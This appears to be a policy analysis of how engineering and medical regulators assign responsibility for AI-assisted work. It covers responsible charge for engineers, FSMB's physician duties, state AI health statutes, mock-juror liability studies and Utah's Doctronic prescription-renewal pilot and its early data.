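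The comparison with an intern is weaker on trust. A supervisor who has worked with an intern for a year knows which tasks the intern tends to get wrong, and the intern may admit to guessing a dimension. Engineer A had no such experience with the software. The ethics board required "at least the same level of scrutiny" for AI-generated technical work as for human work, and an unfamiliar tool surely needs more.

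### When the engineer enters at the end

The main problem with the ruling is that it applies the standard of responsible charge inconsistently. NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering process "from conception to completion," and says that reviewing documents "after preparation without involvement in the design and development process" is not enough. The ethics board quoted this definition in condemning the plans but did not apply it to the report, which the software had also drafted and Engineer A had also checked afterward.

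The two results are partly reconcilable because the report was easier to check than the design. Engineer A had followed the site for more than a year and knew the data before using any software on them. Much of the rest of the report described the chemical's manufacture, use and characteristics, which a reader can verify one statement at a time. A missing safety feature is harder to catch because nothing shown on the drawing is wrong. The reviewer has to know beforehand what the design should contain, and an engineer who worked out the requirements is much more likely to know.

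The ethics board instead wrote that the errors pointed to "insufficient review," which implies that a better review would have been enough. Even a perfect review of finished plans would not meet the strict definition. Engineer A had also gathered the client's information and entered it into the software at the start, but if that counted as involvement in the design, the definition would exclude almost nobody.

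The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards, has a more usable test. NCEES drafts a Model Law and Model Rules for states to adopt, much as the ABA does for lawyers. At their August 2025 meeting, recorded in NCEES's *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025), delegates moved a four-part test from the Model Rules into the Model Law's definition of responsible charge. An engineer in responsible charge must:

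1. have and use the authority to change, reject or approve both work in progress and the final product, "throughout the development of the work";
2. know the project's scope, needs and limitations personally;
3. be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show reasonable knowledge of the work;
4. accept full responsibility for it.

Suppose an AI system receives a site survey and delivers complete plans and calculations for a pumping station 20 minutes later. An engineer then opens the files for the first time. The engineer can accept responsibility, study the project's needs and, with some effort, learn to explain the size of each pump. But the engineer cannot meet the first requirement as written, because they took no part in the work while it was in progress.

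The Model Rules already cover a similar situation, in which an engineer takes over from one who is no longer available or adapts a standard design to a new site. This successor may take responsible charge only by performing all the professional services, including the calculations, the research into building codes and any necessary changes. The successor need not redo non-professional work such as drafting, but has the burden of showing compliance. If engineers must do this much when they take over from another licensed engineer, it would be strange to require less when no engineer made the design.

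Applying the successor rule to AI would limit the time saved. If a design normally takes 60 hours of drafting and 40 hours of engineering, the software could save most of the 60 hours but few of the 40. Repeating the engineering is useful because an engineer who redoes the code research will probably notice a missing safety feature that one who only reads a neat set of drawings could miss. The repetition could still be wasteful when a quicker independent check would show that the design is sound, especially for routine work, and this objection will be stronger if AI designs prove to contain fewer errors than human ones.

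A better solution is to divide the job into stages. The software could propose the design criteria and wait for the engineer's approval, then do the same with the layout and the calculations. The engineer could then change or reject the work while it is in progress. The order in which the software works matters more for engineers than for lawyers, because a lawyer can fully meet the duty to verify citations after the brief is finished, while an engineer's duty depends on what happened before the plans were finished.

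### North Carolina's AI guidelines

North Carolina gives engineers more direction than most of these texts do. Its binding conduct rule, 21 N.C. Admin. Code 56.0701(d), forbids licensees to seal work unless they were in responsible charge of it. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) explains how to comply when using AI. The board approved the guidelines on July 16, 2025.

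Licensees must exercise direct control, oversee everything that goes into the software, and be able to do the work of "reproducing the output" without AI. They may give the software only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. They should not use AI on projects outside their established competence, a rule that would also have ruled out the CD-ROM. They must keep comprehensive records of inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool, and how they validated its results.

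Control over inputs guards against errors that a review of the output would miss. If an engineer gives the software an outdated survey, the finished plan may match the survey and still put a pipe through a new foundation. The requirement can't sensibly extend to the vendor's training data, because the engineer never sees it. The more detailed passages of the guidelines refer only to data that the licensee provides.

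The requirement to reproduce the output is harder to interpret. Suppose the software compares 10,000 pipe layouts and recommends one. An engineer can use ordinary engineering software to calculate whether that layout delivers enough water at the right pressure, but could not repeat the search. The requirement is reasonable if "reproducing" means confirming independently that the recommended layout works. If it means arriving at the same layout without AI, it would rule out some of AI's most valuable uses and do little for safety. The first reading is more sensible, but the licensing board should specify that this is what the requirement means.

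The records matter because the burden of demonstrating responsible charge lies with the licensee, as Evans (2026) notes in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation on behalf of the North Carolina licensing board. An engineer who kept only the final drawing might have controlled the work properly but be unable to prove it.

The guidelines are not themselves a rule, and they use "shall" and "should" somewhat inconsistently. A disciplinary charge would presumably have to rest on the conduct rule. But the guidelines give an investigator specific things to ask for, such as the inputs and the validation procedures, that the words "responsible charge" alone do not suggest.

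### Position Statement 6.10 and Idaho's letter

In August 2025, a month after North Carolina acted, NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 on the responsible use of AI. Delegates approved it on the consent agenda, a list of motions they vote on together without debate. Most of the statement repeats existing duties. Licensees remain responsible for decisions, must not use AI to practice outside their competence, and must check its outputs independently before relying on them. AI results should be verifiable, with documentation of the methods, data sources and assumptions behind them.

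In the statement, NCEES nevertheless urges licensing boards to develop "specific guidelines or rules" on AI, but it does not say which it prefers. The choice matters because guidelines like North Carolina's explain a duty that a board can already enforce, while a binding rule on records would add an obligation. That obligation would be easy to state and check, and it would not go out of date when the software changes.

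Idaho has so far chosen neither. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter to licensees dated January 23, passes on the position statement for their "awareness and consideration." The board had noticed a national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses, and it expected that more guidance or regulation might follow. Idaho has not adopted the statement into law or rule, as the letter makes clear, so an engineer there breaks no rule just by ignoring it. But the letter would make it harder to plead ignorance of the risks in a dispute over careless work.

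NCEES appears to have been in no hurry to write a rule on AI. Its *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), published ahead of the August 2026 meeting, lists 96 motions. None mentions AI in its title, although delegates could also propose motions at the meeting. One committee reviewed the model rules on professional conduct and on seals, and proposed a change to the duty to report violations but nothing on AI.

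Changing the model texts is also slow. For amendments from most committees, delegates approve the proposal, a drafting committee reviews the wording, and delegates vote again at a later annual meeting. A motion published by NCEES (2026) in June would let the organization's directors approve the final wording between meetings, but the directors opposed it. Each state must then decide whether to adopt the amended text. A detailed AI rule could easily be out of date by the time it binds anyone, so there is good reason to leave the details to guidelines that a licensing board can revise on its own.

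Engineers seem to accept the principle that they remain responsible for their work however they use AI. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people, including engineering executives, clients, insurers and licensing officials. All the groups agreed on this principle, but the interviewees were hand-picked, so their agreement does not measure opinion in the profession. The study also describes AI as advancing faster than regulatory guidance, with many firms adopting it through individual experiments and without a clear system of oversight.

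Engineer A's use of AI was one of those experiments. The ethics board criticized only the engineer, but nobody had replaced the retired mentor as a second reader. North Carolina's conduct rules also bind engineering firms, according to Evans, so a licensing board there could ask why a firm let one person try out new software on safety-related plans without anyone else checking the result.

### Complaints, discipline and forged seals

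Case 24-2 is a hypothetical, so it cannot show how licensing boards punish careless use of AI in practice. Disciplinary records are also a poor guide, because there are few cases and investigations of licensees stay confidential until the licensing board issues a citation. Evans reports 164 cases in North Carolina in fiscal 2025, of which 29 percent, or about 48, concerned individual engineers. The state had roughly 34,000 licensed engineers, so there was about one case for every 700. If AI had played a part in one in 20 of those cases, the state would have had two or three such cases.

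Plans are harder for outsiders to check than legal citations. An undersized drain may go unnoticed until a severe storm years later. Members of the public brought 47 percent of North Carolina's engineering cases, other engineers 21 percent, and inspections departments only 5 percent. Engineer A's client knew enough to spot the missing safety features, but many clients hire an engineer because they lack that knowledge.

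Enforcing a general duty also tends to hide the role of AI. If Engineer A were a real licensee in North Carolina, the licensing board would most naturally cite the engineer for sealing plans without responsible charge, as if an unsupervised intern had drawn them. The published decision might not mention software. A lack of AI cases in the disciplinary record would therefore be weak evidence that engineers are using AI carefully. It would show at most that licensing boards had not yet needed a separate charge for AI use.

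Of the ways people misuse AI, forgery appears to worry these regulators most. Evans warns that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents, and the incoming president of NCEES described a growing threat from people who use it to steal licensees' identities. Licensing boards were already seeing more forged seals, often on plans sold through freelance websites by people who copy a real engineer's name and license number. Often, no one discovers the fraud until someone questions the work.

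Stricter supervision duties cannot stop a forger who has no license to lose, and many of the freelancers are overseas. An NCEES committee therefore recommended that licensing boards refer such cases to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. Another NCEES committee heard a proposal to replace the traditional seal with digital authentication like that used in online banking. Digital authentication would make an engineer's seal much harder to steal, but Engineer A could still have used it to seal the defective plans.

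## Medical boards' 2024 policy and the state statutes on AI in care

Medicine has no equivalent of the engineer's seal, and no rule requires physicians to be involved in a piece of work from the start. A radiologist may see an AI system's finding before looking at the scan. Medical boards care more about whether the physician then exercised judgment and can explain the decision.

The fullest statement of this position is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the 70 boards that license and discipline American physicians. FSMB's delegates adopted the policy in April 2024, but it is only advisory. According to Payne's *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (2024), FSMB has no authority over physicians, and each board may adopt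 all, part or none of the policy. Several state legislatures have since passed AI-specific statutes on medical care, some of which bind companies that no board licenses.

### The duties in the 2024 policy

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) reasons that because boards license physicians and have no authority over software, the physician "is ultimately responsible for the use of AI," even when a hospital chose and supplied the tool. It presents this as an application of existing duties and warns boards against over-regulation.

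A board's scrutiny should increase as the tool's work comes closer to practicing medicine. Administrative software is at the low end of the Federation of State Medical Boards' (FSMB) scale. Decision support, software that helps a physician choose a diagnosis or treatment, is at the high end, with chatbots and talk therapy just below it, according to an article on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary.

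Under FSMB's policy, physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for how they respond to its recommendations. If they follow a recommendation, they need their own reason for doing so, even if the patient does well. If they reject it, they should record why and be ready to defend the decision. FSMB states that "failure to apply human judgement to any output of AI is a violation" of professional duty. Some systems are too complex for anyone to trace how they reached a result. FSMB would still allow them, but it expects the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation of the result and explain why following or ignoring it met the standard of care.

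The duty of competence covers both overuse and underuse of AI. Physicians who rely on it too heavily may misdiagnose patients and lose skills, while those who ignore it may deny patients better care. FSMB therefore recommends continuing education on AI. Physicians must also check the notes that AI writes during appointments. Poor record-keeping was the basis for 6 percent of boards' disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019.

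FSMB asks more of physicians on consent than the ABA asks of lawyers, who have no general obligation to tell clients that they use AI. Under FSMB's policy, physicians should obtain a patient's consent before using an AI tool in that patient's care, disclose when and how they use it, and know how it protects health information. They must also be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options themselves, because an AI-written list of risks does not amount to informed consent.

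### A wrong dose and a correct warning

Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends a full dose of an antibiotic for a 70-year-old woman with a kidney infection. The recommendation doesn't account for that morning's blood test, which shows that her kidneys are failing and will clear the drug too slowly.

Dr. Novak accepts the AI tool's recommended dose without opening the test results, and the drug damages the woman's hearing. A medical board would probably treat this as if a junior colleague had suggested the dose. Careful physicians check kidney function before prescribing such a drug, and the tool's recommendation does not excuse skipping that check. Novak would have breached this duty even if the woman had recovered fully, though nobody would have complained.

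But if Novak had checked the result and the laboratory had reported it wrongly, Novak would have a good defense. Read alone, FSMB's statement that physicians "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" would mean punishing them even when they were not at fault. The rest of the policy refers to the standard of care, which is the fairer test and the one boards are used to applying.

Dr. Reyes, given the same recommendation, notices the blood test, prescribes a safer dose and writes one sentence in the record explaining why, which satisfies the policy. The policy would be harder to satisfy if Reyes had simply preferred another, equally acceptable antibiotic. FSMB wrote that the reason for disagreeing with AI should generally be that its recommendation would fall below the standard of care. Read literally, this gives physicians no good reason to choose one acceptable treatment when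 the software has recommended another. A board that adopts the policy should leave out the sentence about reasons for disagreeing.

Rejecting an AI tool's advice is most risky for the physician when the advice is right. Suppose the tool warns that the infection has spread to the woman's blood. Reyes thinks she looks well and sends her home, and she returns the next day in shock. The board would ask whether a careful physician who had seen the warning would have sent her home. It would help Reyes to have recorded the woman's normal pulse and temperature, but dismissing the alert without comment would look bad. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Payne that a physician's lawyer would not want a jury to hear about ignored alerts that could have saved the patient.

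### The American Medical Association's objection

The American Medical Association (AMA) objected within weeks. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then its president, complained that FSMB had created a new duty and that it wanted physicians to be "solely liable" for harm from AI tools. He made the same complaint about a new federal rule. That rule requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms, according to the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*.

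The AMA wants liability to fall on whoever is best positioned to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints the AMA's policies on this. Under them, if a hospital requires physicians to use a tool and the requirement prevents them from reducing its risks, the hospital should bear all the liability. Developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance. Physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality.

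This makes economic sense for many errors. Suppose a tool converts a laboratory unit wrongly, and 2,000 physicians each use it 10 times a day. If each check takes a minute, together they spend 333 hours a day checking for a fault the developer could fix once. Physicians are better placed to catch other errors, such as when a patient is obviously sicker than the record suggests.

FSMB's reply, implicit in its policy, is that a board has power only over its licensees. A reprimand for Dr. Novak also does not prevent a court from making the developer pay the patient. FSMB asked hospitals to give physicians performance reports on AI tools and called for tools that boards could audit, but it could not require either.

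The reply defends the boards well, but it does not fully answer the AMA's complaint. If boards can discipline only physicians and no other regulator acts, only the physician will be disciplined, even when someone else could have prevented the harm more easily. Cohen was surprised by how heavily FSMB emphasized physicians. He thought developers, and hospitals that buy or install AI badly, should share the liability, although he saw obstacles to suing developers.

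Physicians interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of how to design medical AI around legal risk, also expected to be held responsible for what AI recommends. One had testified in a malpractice case in which a physician consulted a colleague, departed from professional guidelines and was liable for the patient's injury. The interviewee thought the law would treat advice from AI the same way. Because following a hospital's own guidelines helps protect a physician from liability, another interviewee wanted AI tools to show whether a recommendation agreed with them, a change that only a developer or a hospital could make.

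### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

An executive at the insurer The Doctors Company told Medical Economics in *AI on trial* that judges have so far relied on traditional malpractice principles when AI is involved. Real cases are still too few to show a pattern, so researchers present hypothetical cases to potential jurors.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment. Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harms her. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision. The analysis covered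 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose the patient received | AI's recommendation | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
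| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Among the Americans, following the AI's recommendation raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose Ella received, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points whatever the AI had recommended. The rating was lowest when the physician gave the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the two effects worked against each other, and accepting or rejecting its advice made no significant difference. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage physicians from using AI.

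That conclusion seems right for a physician deciding whether to accept a recommendation, but the same results show that disagreeing with AI has a downside. The study was also limited to a single cancer case, and participants rated reasonableness alone at home instead of reaching a verdict together after hearing witnesses. The data are from 2023 and 2024, so opinions may have changed.

How a physician disagrees also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in March 2026, in which participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while others read that the radiologist had looked at it both before and after. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage in both versions.

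AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient after reading about a single look, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) after reading about a double look. The second figure was close to the one for a radiologist who used no AI. The first look in a double look is evidence that the radiologist formed an independent opinion, which FSMB wants from physicians. But it takes time, and in this case it did not help the patient.

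In 2025 the same research team tested the radiology case on a larger group, which 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* puts at 1,334 participants. They were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed with it, and learning how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. If half of a tool's alarms are false, dismissing one looks less careless. Hospitals that know a tool's error rate therefore have a reason to record it.

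These experiments give physicians a reason to defer to AI beyond any automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that if a radiologist disagrees with AI and turns out to be wrong, it will be "used against" them. Radiologists may then order unnecessary follow-up tests at the patient's expense. FSMB's requirement that physicians record why they disagreed can protect a careful physician in court, but it also makes agreement the easier choice for a busy one.

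### The state statutes

Four statutes show what legislatures have done instead.

| Statute | Who must comply | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices | Generative AI writes or speaks to a patient about clinical information | Facility and clinic regulators, and the medical boards for physicians |
| California AB 489 | Anyone who develops or deploys the AI | The AI or its advertising implies a health care license | The licensing board for that profession |
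| Texas SB 1188 | Health care practitioners | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | The attorney general, who can seek civil penalties |
| Illinois AI therapy act | Therapists and anyone else offering therapy | AI provides therapy or takes over a therapist's decisions | The state's professional licensing department |

Under AB 3030, an AI-generated message about a patient's health must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) requires the notice at the top of an email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a phone call. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt, so the requirement covers only unchecked messages, where patients most need the notice. But the legislature did not define "reviewed," so a nurse can glance at a batch of messages and send them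 all without the notice.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends an old rule to AI. California already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use titles such as "doctor" in ways that imply a medical license. The bill makes those rules enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI, and it also forbids AI to imply that its advice comes from a licensed human. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and a licensing board can seek a court order to stop it.

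Existing law arguably covered some of this conduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) notes that false advertising and false claims to qualifications were already illegal, and says the bill makes it "crystal clear" that the prohibitions apply to AI. The Medical Board of California supported the bill, which gave the board clear authority over companies it does not license.

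Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 1, 2025, stays closer to FSMB's policy. Practitioners may use AI for diagnosis, including to recommend treatment, if they act within the scope of their license and review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell their patients that they use AI. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* points out that the statute does not specify how. A line in the intake forms might therefore be enough, though patients would learn little from it. The statute mainly adds a binding disclosure rule and the threat of civil penalties to the general duties.

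Illinois went furthest with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025. The act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems." A company may not offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, under conditions, for tasks such as taking notes. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

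Georgia's House Bill 887 would have required "meaningful review" of AI outputs used in care, but it died in committee after its last recorded action on January 11, 2024, according to LegiScan's *GA HB887* (2024). The JD Supra article incorrectly reports that the bill became law in 2024, so Georgia does not belong on this list. Georgia had earlier enacted HB 203, which expressly permits AI tools in clinical settings, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Georgia Bills Target AI in Healthcare*.

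The oldest of the four statutes took effect on January 1, 2025, so regulators have had less than two years to enforce any of them. Some violations will be much easier to detect than others. Anyone can open a chatbot that calls itself a doctor and save the conversation, and a company that sells AI therapy has to advertise it. But a patient who receives a message without the AB 3030 notice will probably assume that a person wrote or checked it, and a Texas patient whose physician never mentions AI has no reason to suspect a violation.

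### Developers, insurers and chatbots without a physician

AB 489 and the Illinois act apply to companies that a medical board could not discipline under a physician's duties. If a company in another state runs a "nurse advice" chatbot for Californians and employs no nurses, a board has no licensee whose judgment it could examine. AB 489 still lets the nursing board go to court to stop the company from using the title.

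FSMB's policy also largely does not apply to insurers. The American Medical Association cites ProPublica's reporting that Cigna, a health insurer, used software to deny 300,000 claims in two months, with an average of 1.2 seconds of review each. Even a treating physician who exercises excellent judgment can be unable to provide care that the insurer refuses to cover. A legislature can regulate the insurer directly, as Georgia's failed bill would have done by prohibiting certain coverage decisions made with AI.

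Each statute covers only the conduct its drafters singled out. AB 489 concerns what an AI system claims to be, so a chatbot that correctly describes itself as software can give terrible advice without violating it. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, is suing OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT that he says nearly killed him. He alleges that he relied on the chatbot for continuing guidance and delayed seeking care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should not replace medical care. A rule like AB 489 does little for someone in his position. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes the suit as possibly the first to test whether product liability law covers the design of such a chatbot. The suit also relies on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as negligence.

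Texas's SB 1188 does not seem to cover physicians who use AI only to write notes, although a note that records the wrong allergy could be as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis. These physicians still have the general duty to keep accurate records.

Definitions cause a similar problem in AB 3030, which applies only to AI that creates new content. Mondaq's *California passes law regulating generative AI use in healthcare* contrasts this with software that makes a prediction or recommendation from existing data. A clinic may therefore use a predictive model to decide which patients to call back, without telling those it leaves out. This distinction was already awkward in 2024 and is becoming more so, because the same language model can now read a patient's record, estimate the risk of a stroke and write the message about it. AB 3030's narrow trigger will become outdated sooner than California's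 broader general definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers outputs from its inputs.

Whether the Illinois act applies to a product depends on what counts as therapy. A company could call its product a "companion" or a "wellness coach," and regulators would then have to prove that the conversations were therapy. A general chatbot is even harder to classify because the same person may ask it for a recipe and later talk to it about suicide.

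FSMB anticipated part of this problem in its 2024 policy, which urged boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine so that they could continue to oversee those who provide care, "human or otherwise." Kristi Kung, a health care lawyer, asked Payne whether that meant licensing AI and thereby regulating its developers. In March 2026 Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, proposed that the AMA draft model legislation to prevent FSMB from enabling AI "providers" to obtain independent licenses. Two months later FSMB set up a group to study AI that performs clinical functions with little or no physician supervision.

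## Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one, something a medical board would normally treat as practicing medicine without a license. The state left its licensing law unchanged but agreed not to enforce parts of it against one company, Doctronic, whose system has been renewing prescriptions for common long-term drugs since January 2026. In the latest public accounts, from the summer of 2026, physicians were still approving every renewal, so the most important part of the test, renewal without that approval, may not have started.

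### A waiver by agreement

In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement," which relaxes or waives a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses and disciplines Utah's clinicians. The office can cancel an agreement at any time and for any reason. It uses these trials mainly to gather evidence on whether the state should change the rule.

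Lawyers and officials often call such a program a regulatory sandbox. The name is a little misleading because the testing happens in the real world, not in a controlled environment, as the law firm Manatt points out in *Testing the Future of AI*. Texas, Arizona and Delaware also have sandbox frameworks, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers of federal rules for up to ten years. A waiver that long would be closer to an exemption than a trial. Utah's agreements initially last 12 months at most.

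The parties signed Doctronic's agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025, although the state published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Under the agreement, the division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also will not discipline a clinician who works for Doctronic merely for being named as the prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the clinician does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. The software does not have to keep the medical records that telehealth providers must make available to their patients. All other law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue.

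The waiver depends on the use of AI, but unlike the statutes in California, Texas and Illinois, it removes duties. It replaces them with contract terms that only Doctronic has to follow.

### How a renewal works

A patient opens a free account, proves their identity and photographs the label on their medication. The system compares the label with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, allergies, other medications, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

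The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. The list of about 190 drugs includes statins, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners, but no controlled substances or injections.

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterward. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

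The agreement also lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no target figure for any of them. The office must approve the move to phase two and uses its own judgment about what is good enough.

The office has since made the first threshold harder to reach by requiring each group of medications to advance separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, Doctronic would need at least 2,250 physician-reviewed prescriptions before the whole list could advance. The change makes sense because a good record with allergy pills is poor evidence that the system will handle blood thinners well.

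The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes phase two as a check of 10 percent of cases, which conflicts with the agreement's requirement to review every decision for 1,000 patients. The office's list of contract changes includes no such reduction. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. In late November, the office's website still listed Doctronic among the renewal pilots but did not show whether the office had extended the term.

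### The Medical Licensing Board's letter

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the office to suspend the program immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making," because a physician has to adjust doses and check for side effects and new drug interactions. Without an assessment, patients might keep refilling outdated treatment for months or years. The members also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

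The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a physician approved every renewal in phase one, so the program already met the standard of care. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The directors also reminded the members that their board only advises the division, and said that writing such a letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the purpose of the state's open-meetings law.

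The board members were right about what can go wrong, but their letter describes refills as more careful than they often are. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that physicians covering for a colleague often approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may also dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval. The office conceded that these comparisons were not a complete defense. An emergency refill supplies a patient until they reach a prescriber, whereas Doctronic's system takes the prescriber's place for that renewal. A patient's history also matters most in long-term illness, and a record of filled prescriptions does not show worsening kidney trouble, falling blood pressure or a recent pregnancy.

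The office therefore considered barring Doctronic from renewing a prescription unless it could retrieve the patient's health records or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept the appointment, and record why any patient declined. Its main reason was that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which the records would matter most.

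That reasoning is not convincing for every drug. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the same memo identifies kidney tests as relevant to it. The office also proposed requiring current laboratory results before renewals of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. But a strict rule for all drugs would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1 percent of Utah adults by one estimate and may benefit most from the service. It would be better to require records or a recent test only where they could change the decision, as the office's proposals for the higher-risk drugs partly do.

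The state's reply is strong for phase one but doesn't address the later phases. The pilot tests whether physicians can stop approving each renewal, and the board members objected to that goal. Even in phase one, the reviewing physician mostly sees what the AI collected. If a patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis, the physician probably won't know about it either. Still, the state had good reason to continue, because suspending the program in April would have stopped evidence collection when patients were best protected.

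The board members had the better case on consultation. The state had consulted clinicians, and its licensing division had signed the agreement, so it does not seem to have broken any rule. But the clinicians who reviewed the plan had left flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, on the list. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about drugs of that kind. In May the office proposed removing flecainide, and it has since removed both that drug and butalbital, a headache drug. If the state had asked the board before launch, it might have removed flecainide before any patient could renew it.

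The two sides now have a joint working group. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, Utah officials asked for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals.

### The first five months of data

The state published results in May. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare come out as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
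| First physician agreed | 655 |
| Only a second physician agreed | 43 |
| Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 280 |
| Physician thought this was right | 193 |
| Physician thought this was too cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians agreed with 97 percent of the recommendations.

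The 97 percent figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 cases that the first ones approved, they would probably have questioned some of them. The state told the board that physicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That may well be true, but agreement does not show that the renewals were safe, because the physicians relied on information the AI had collected.

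Doctronic has also promoted a higher figure, stating that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The figure apparently comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which it described in its application to the state. Urgent care involves diagnosing problems such as a sore throat, which is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner.

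Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of renewals behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The number matters because a small sample can miss rare harms. For example, if 250 renewals had caused no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean serious harm to 1,200 people.

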